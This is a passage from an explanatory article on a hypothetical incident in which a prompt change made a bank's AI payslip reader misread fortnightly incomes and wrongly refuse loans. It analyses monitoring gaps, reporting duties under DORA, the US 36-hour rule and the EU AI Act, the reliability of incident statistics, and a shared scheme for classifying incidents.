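Errors can also favour the customer. If a prompt made the system treat applicants' incomes as double the true figure, some would receive loans they couldn't afford. The bank can't simply demand the money back, so it would need to watch those accounts for early signs of difficulty and offer easier terms.

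The wrong incomes may also have reached other systems, such as the one that sets credit card limits. The bank needs to correct those copies and remove the 520 records from the training data for its next credit model.

### Why the trial didn't reveal the fault

By Wednesday the engineers have added fortnightly payslips to the tests for every new prompt. The later review, which Nelson and colleagues call an after-action report, records the incident, the response and the lessons. The hardest question for this bank is why nobody noticed such an obvious fault during the first six days of a trial meant to find such faults.

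Each day, the trial included about 40 applicants who were paid fortnightly. The bank declined 32 of them instead of 12, but this raised its overall decline rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A chart that separated applicants by prompt version and pay frequency would have shown declines jump by nearly seven standard deviations on the first day. The trial exposed only a few people to the new prompt, as intended, but nobody had set up separate monitoring for them.

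### DORA's definition of a major incident

The bank's response also has to meet legal deadlines. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major incidents that involve information and communication technology (ICT). Under DORA, an ICT-related incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services, according to *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025) by Germany's regulator, BaFin.

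It's debatable whether prompt 15 meets the first condition. Nobody attacked the bank, and its software followed the approved prompt. But firms regularly report technical failures under DORA, so "security" can't mean only protection from attackers.

The rules on data are no clearer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the criteria for major incidents, counts a "non-authorised modification of data" that makes the data inaccurate. Nobody authorised the bank to halve people's incomes, but the change resulted from a prompt that an employee had authorised. An unapproved edit, like those alleged at Two Sigma, would fit this wording much better.

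If the failure counts as an ICT-related incident, the bank must decide whether it's major. To be major, the incident must have affected critical services, which include financial services that need a licence or that authorities supervise. It must also meet at least two of six thresholds.

| Criterion | Main thresholds | The invented failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of daily transactions | Not met; under 3% of Tuesday's applicants |
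| Reputation | Media coverage, or repeated complaints from different clients | Met if several refused applicants complain |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime of systems behind a critical function | Met, because of the six-day trial |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states | Not met if the bank lends in one country |
| Data losses | Harm to data that affects business objectives or the ability to meet regulatory requirements | Arguable |
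| Cost | More than €100,000 | Depends on how many refused applicants return |

The cost includes lost revenue, compensation, staff time and legal advice, but excludes later improvements to the system. Suppose the bank loses €300 of revenue on each of the 260 refused applicants, €78,000 in all. Refunds of €18,000, overtime of €12,000 and legal fees of €15,000 bring the total to €123,000. The failure then meets the thresholds for cost and duration, so it is major. If half of the refused applicants accept a new offer, the cost falls to €84,000 and the failure may not be major.

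Without the search for prompt 15's hash, the bank would have recorded a ten-hour fault with 140 wrongful refusals, and probably reported nothing.

The rules treat malicious access more strictly. A successful intrusion that may lead to data losses counts as major without meeting a second threshold. If the login at 01:40 had come from a thief who could read customer files, the bank would have had to report it even if no customer had yet lost anything.

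Several small faults also count as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms have to check for this every month. A bank whose prompts repeatedly cause its model to misread unusual payslips should therefore keep a list of the minor cases.

### DORA's deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the last intermediate one.

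If the invented bank classifies the failure as major at 15:00 on Tuesday, it has until 19:00 to send the notification. If it instead finds the trial on Wednesday and classifies the failure at 16:00, more than 24 hours after the alert, it still has four hours from classification, until 20:00 that day. If it sends the notification at 20:00, the intermediate report is due at 20:00 on Saturday. Many other firms can wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls at a weekend, but banks can't do that for the first two reports.

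A slow classification therefore delays the notification, which is necessary when the facts emerge late but also gives firms a reason to put off classification. The notification has to include the times of detection and classification, so the supervisor can see the gap and ask about it. The regulation doesn't specify whether a firm becomes aware when an alert arrives or when somebody confirms it, so it's safest to count from the alert.

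Payment errors may fall under DORA more easily than lending errors. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, a law firm's copy of the Act's definitions, shows that a payment-related incident can qualify "whether ICT-related or not". So if an agent sent customers' money to the wrong accounts, the bank wouldn't first have to decide whether the mistake had compromised the security of its systems.

### The US rule of 36 hours

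In the United States, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC adopted a notification rule for banks in November 2021. A bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. The deadline runs from that determination, not from the first alert, so a bank can investigate first. The bank can give notice by phone or email.

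The rule covers an event only if it actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, whether or not an attacker caused it. The harm must also have materially disrupted the bank's operations or be reasonably likely to do so. Examples are an inability to serve a material portion of its customers, the failure of a business line that would cause a material loss, or a threat to the country's financial stability.

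The halved incomes arguably harmed the integrity of the bank's data. But the bank went on lending, and fewer than 3% of Tuesday's applicants had the type of payslip that the prompt led the model to misread. The bank would probably conclude that it had nothing to report. It could conclude otherwise if the fault had lasted for weeks or affected most applicants.

A company that provides services to banks must separately tell its bank customers, as soon as possible, about any incident that has materially disrupted or degraded those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. A supplier can easily recognise such an incident when its payslip reader goes offline. It may not know there is a problem if the reader answers every request promptly but gets 8% of them wrong, so the bank's contract should also require notice of errors and model changes.

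### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the effects of an AI system than on outages. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The main duty to report a serious incident falls on the provider, meaning the company that developed the system, or had it developed, and put it into service under its own name. A bank that built its own credit model is the provider, while one that uses somebody else's system is the deployer and has to inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

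A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Financial firms that already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only these breaches of fundamental rights law for their high-risk systems. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Deaths and some other cases have shorter deadlines. For lending, reports generally go to the financial supervisor.

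A mistaken refusal does not by itself breach fundamental rights, but this fault could amount to indirect discrimination, because people paid fortnightly may differ from other applicants in sex or ethnic origin. The invented bank should check for this well before the 15 days are over. If it finds no such effect, the AI Act probably doesn't require a report either.

The Act also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Keeping a copy of prompt 15 and its settings makes it much easier for the bank to stop the harm quickly and still comply.

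The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank should confirm which date is in force.

### Wrong decisions that nobody has to report

The table compares the honest mistake with a version in which an intruder steals a password and edits the prompt.

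| Rule | Deadline | Honest mistake | Intruder's edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | Four hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Report only if it counts as an ICT-related incident and meets two thresholds | Report if the access may lead to data losses |
| US banking rule | 36 hours from determination | Probably no report | Report only if material disruption has occurred or is reasonably likely |
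| EU AI Act | Usually 15 days from awareness | Report if it breached fundamental rights | Same test |

The applicants suffer the same harm in both cases, and they are unlikely to discover the error themselves, because they know that the bank refused them but not that it misread their payslips. If the bank also fails to notice the error, or corrects only the software, no supervisor will hear about it.

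There is a good argument for leaving small errors out of urgent reporting. A bank that makes 10,000 decisions a day will always get some wrong, and a four-hour deadline for each would send supervisors too many trivial reports. Banks could instead submit a quarterly list of faults that changed customers' outcomes, with the number of people affected and whether the bank had corrected their decisions. This would take much less work than urgent reports and cover most of the gap in reporting.

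### What the incident figures count

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) surveyed 340 people between January and March 2026. Of these, 20% reported a known AI-related security incident, and another 21% weren't sure whether one had occurred. The sponsor, Anjuna, sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from concern about such incidents.

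Nearly a third of respondents skipped the question. If the percentages exclude those people, only about 46 respondents reported an incident, or 14% of everyone surveyed. The alliance recruited respondents partly through its own membership and events, and some worked for cloud companies or regulators. Several respondents may also have worked for the same bank. The alliance describes the results as directional.

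The respondents who weren't sure may work at firms that monitor their AI poorly, or in jobs where they wouldn't hear about incidents. The question was also about security. One security chief described staff who had put customer records into a public language model, which is a very different problem from wrongly refusing a loan.

Official figures are better on incidents in general, but they don't separate out those involving AI. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) is the first annual count under DORA. Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance* (2026) gives the total as 3,383, or about 0.18 per firm, so an average firm would report one every five or six years.

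According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, system failures accounted for 51% of these incidents and cybersecurity for about 10%. About 29% began with a failure at an outside provider. Two-thirds caused little or no disruption. The reporting regulation doesn't require firms to state whether AI was involved, so nobody can count the incidents that involved AI from the information it requires.

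The count depends on what firms choose to report. Mondaq's *AFM Publishes Letter Reminding Firms Of DORA Reporting Requirements For Serious ICT* describes a May 2026 letter in which the Dutch markets regulator told firms that it had received fewer reports than expected, possibly because some weren't complying. Pillsbury, a law firm, also points to inconsistent reporting across the EU. One event can produce many reports, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal did in April 2025. The number of reports may therefore be quite different from the number of separate failures.

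### A shared way to classify incidents and near misses

Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared incident information among the main obstacles to monitoring AI, and found that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance. The FSB's draft encourages firms to share information about AI incidents, near misses and declining performance. AIUC supports this but wants everyone to use the same minimum set of categories. The table applies AIUC's proposal to the invented failure.

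| Category | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source of failure | Configuration: a new prompt |
| Type of failure | Erroneous action: the system refused eligible applicants |
| Consequence | Customer harm: 260 wrongful refusals, and some loans at too high a rate |
| Detection | Decline-rate monitor, nine hours after full release and over six days after the trial began |
| System and suppliers | Payslip reader, prompt 15, with a supplier's language model |
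| Control that limited the loss | Human review of applicants with fortnightly pay |
| Correction | Old prompt restored, new tests added, past decisions rerun |

If a test had caught prompt 15 before its trial, most of the entries would be similar, but the consequence would be "avoided harm". Such near misses are worth recording because they show which checks work and let a bank learn without harm to customers.

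Two banks could still classify the same failure differently. One might blame the prompt, and the other the colleague who approved it, which AIUC would count as a failure of human oversight. Letting firms record both a main cause and a contributing one would help. Firms may also fear that a supervisor or a claimant's lawyer will use their records against them, and AIUC acknowledges the need to protect confidential and legally privileged information. AIUC also has an interest in the outcome, because its response promotes controls from its own standard, AIUC-1.

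The benefit would be greatest for faults in products that many banks share. Suppose a supplier's update makes the payslip reader misread some incomes at 20 banks, and each wrongly refuses 30 people before fixing the problem. No bank comes close to DORA's threshold for clients affected, and each may think its own settings were at fault. If all 20 recorded the supplier, the model version and the date in the same way, somebody comparing the records could trace all 600 wrongful refusals to one update.
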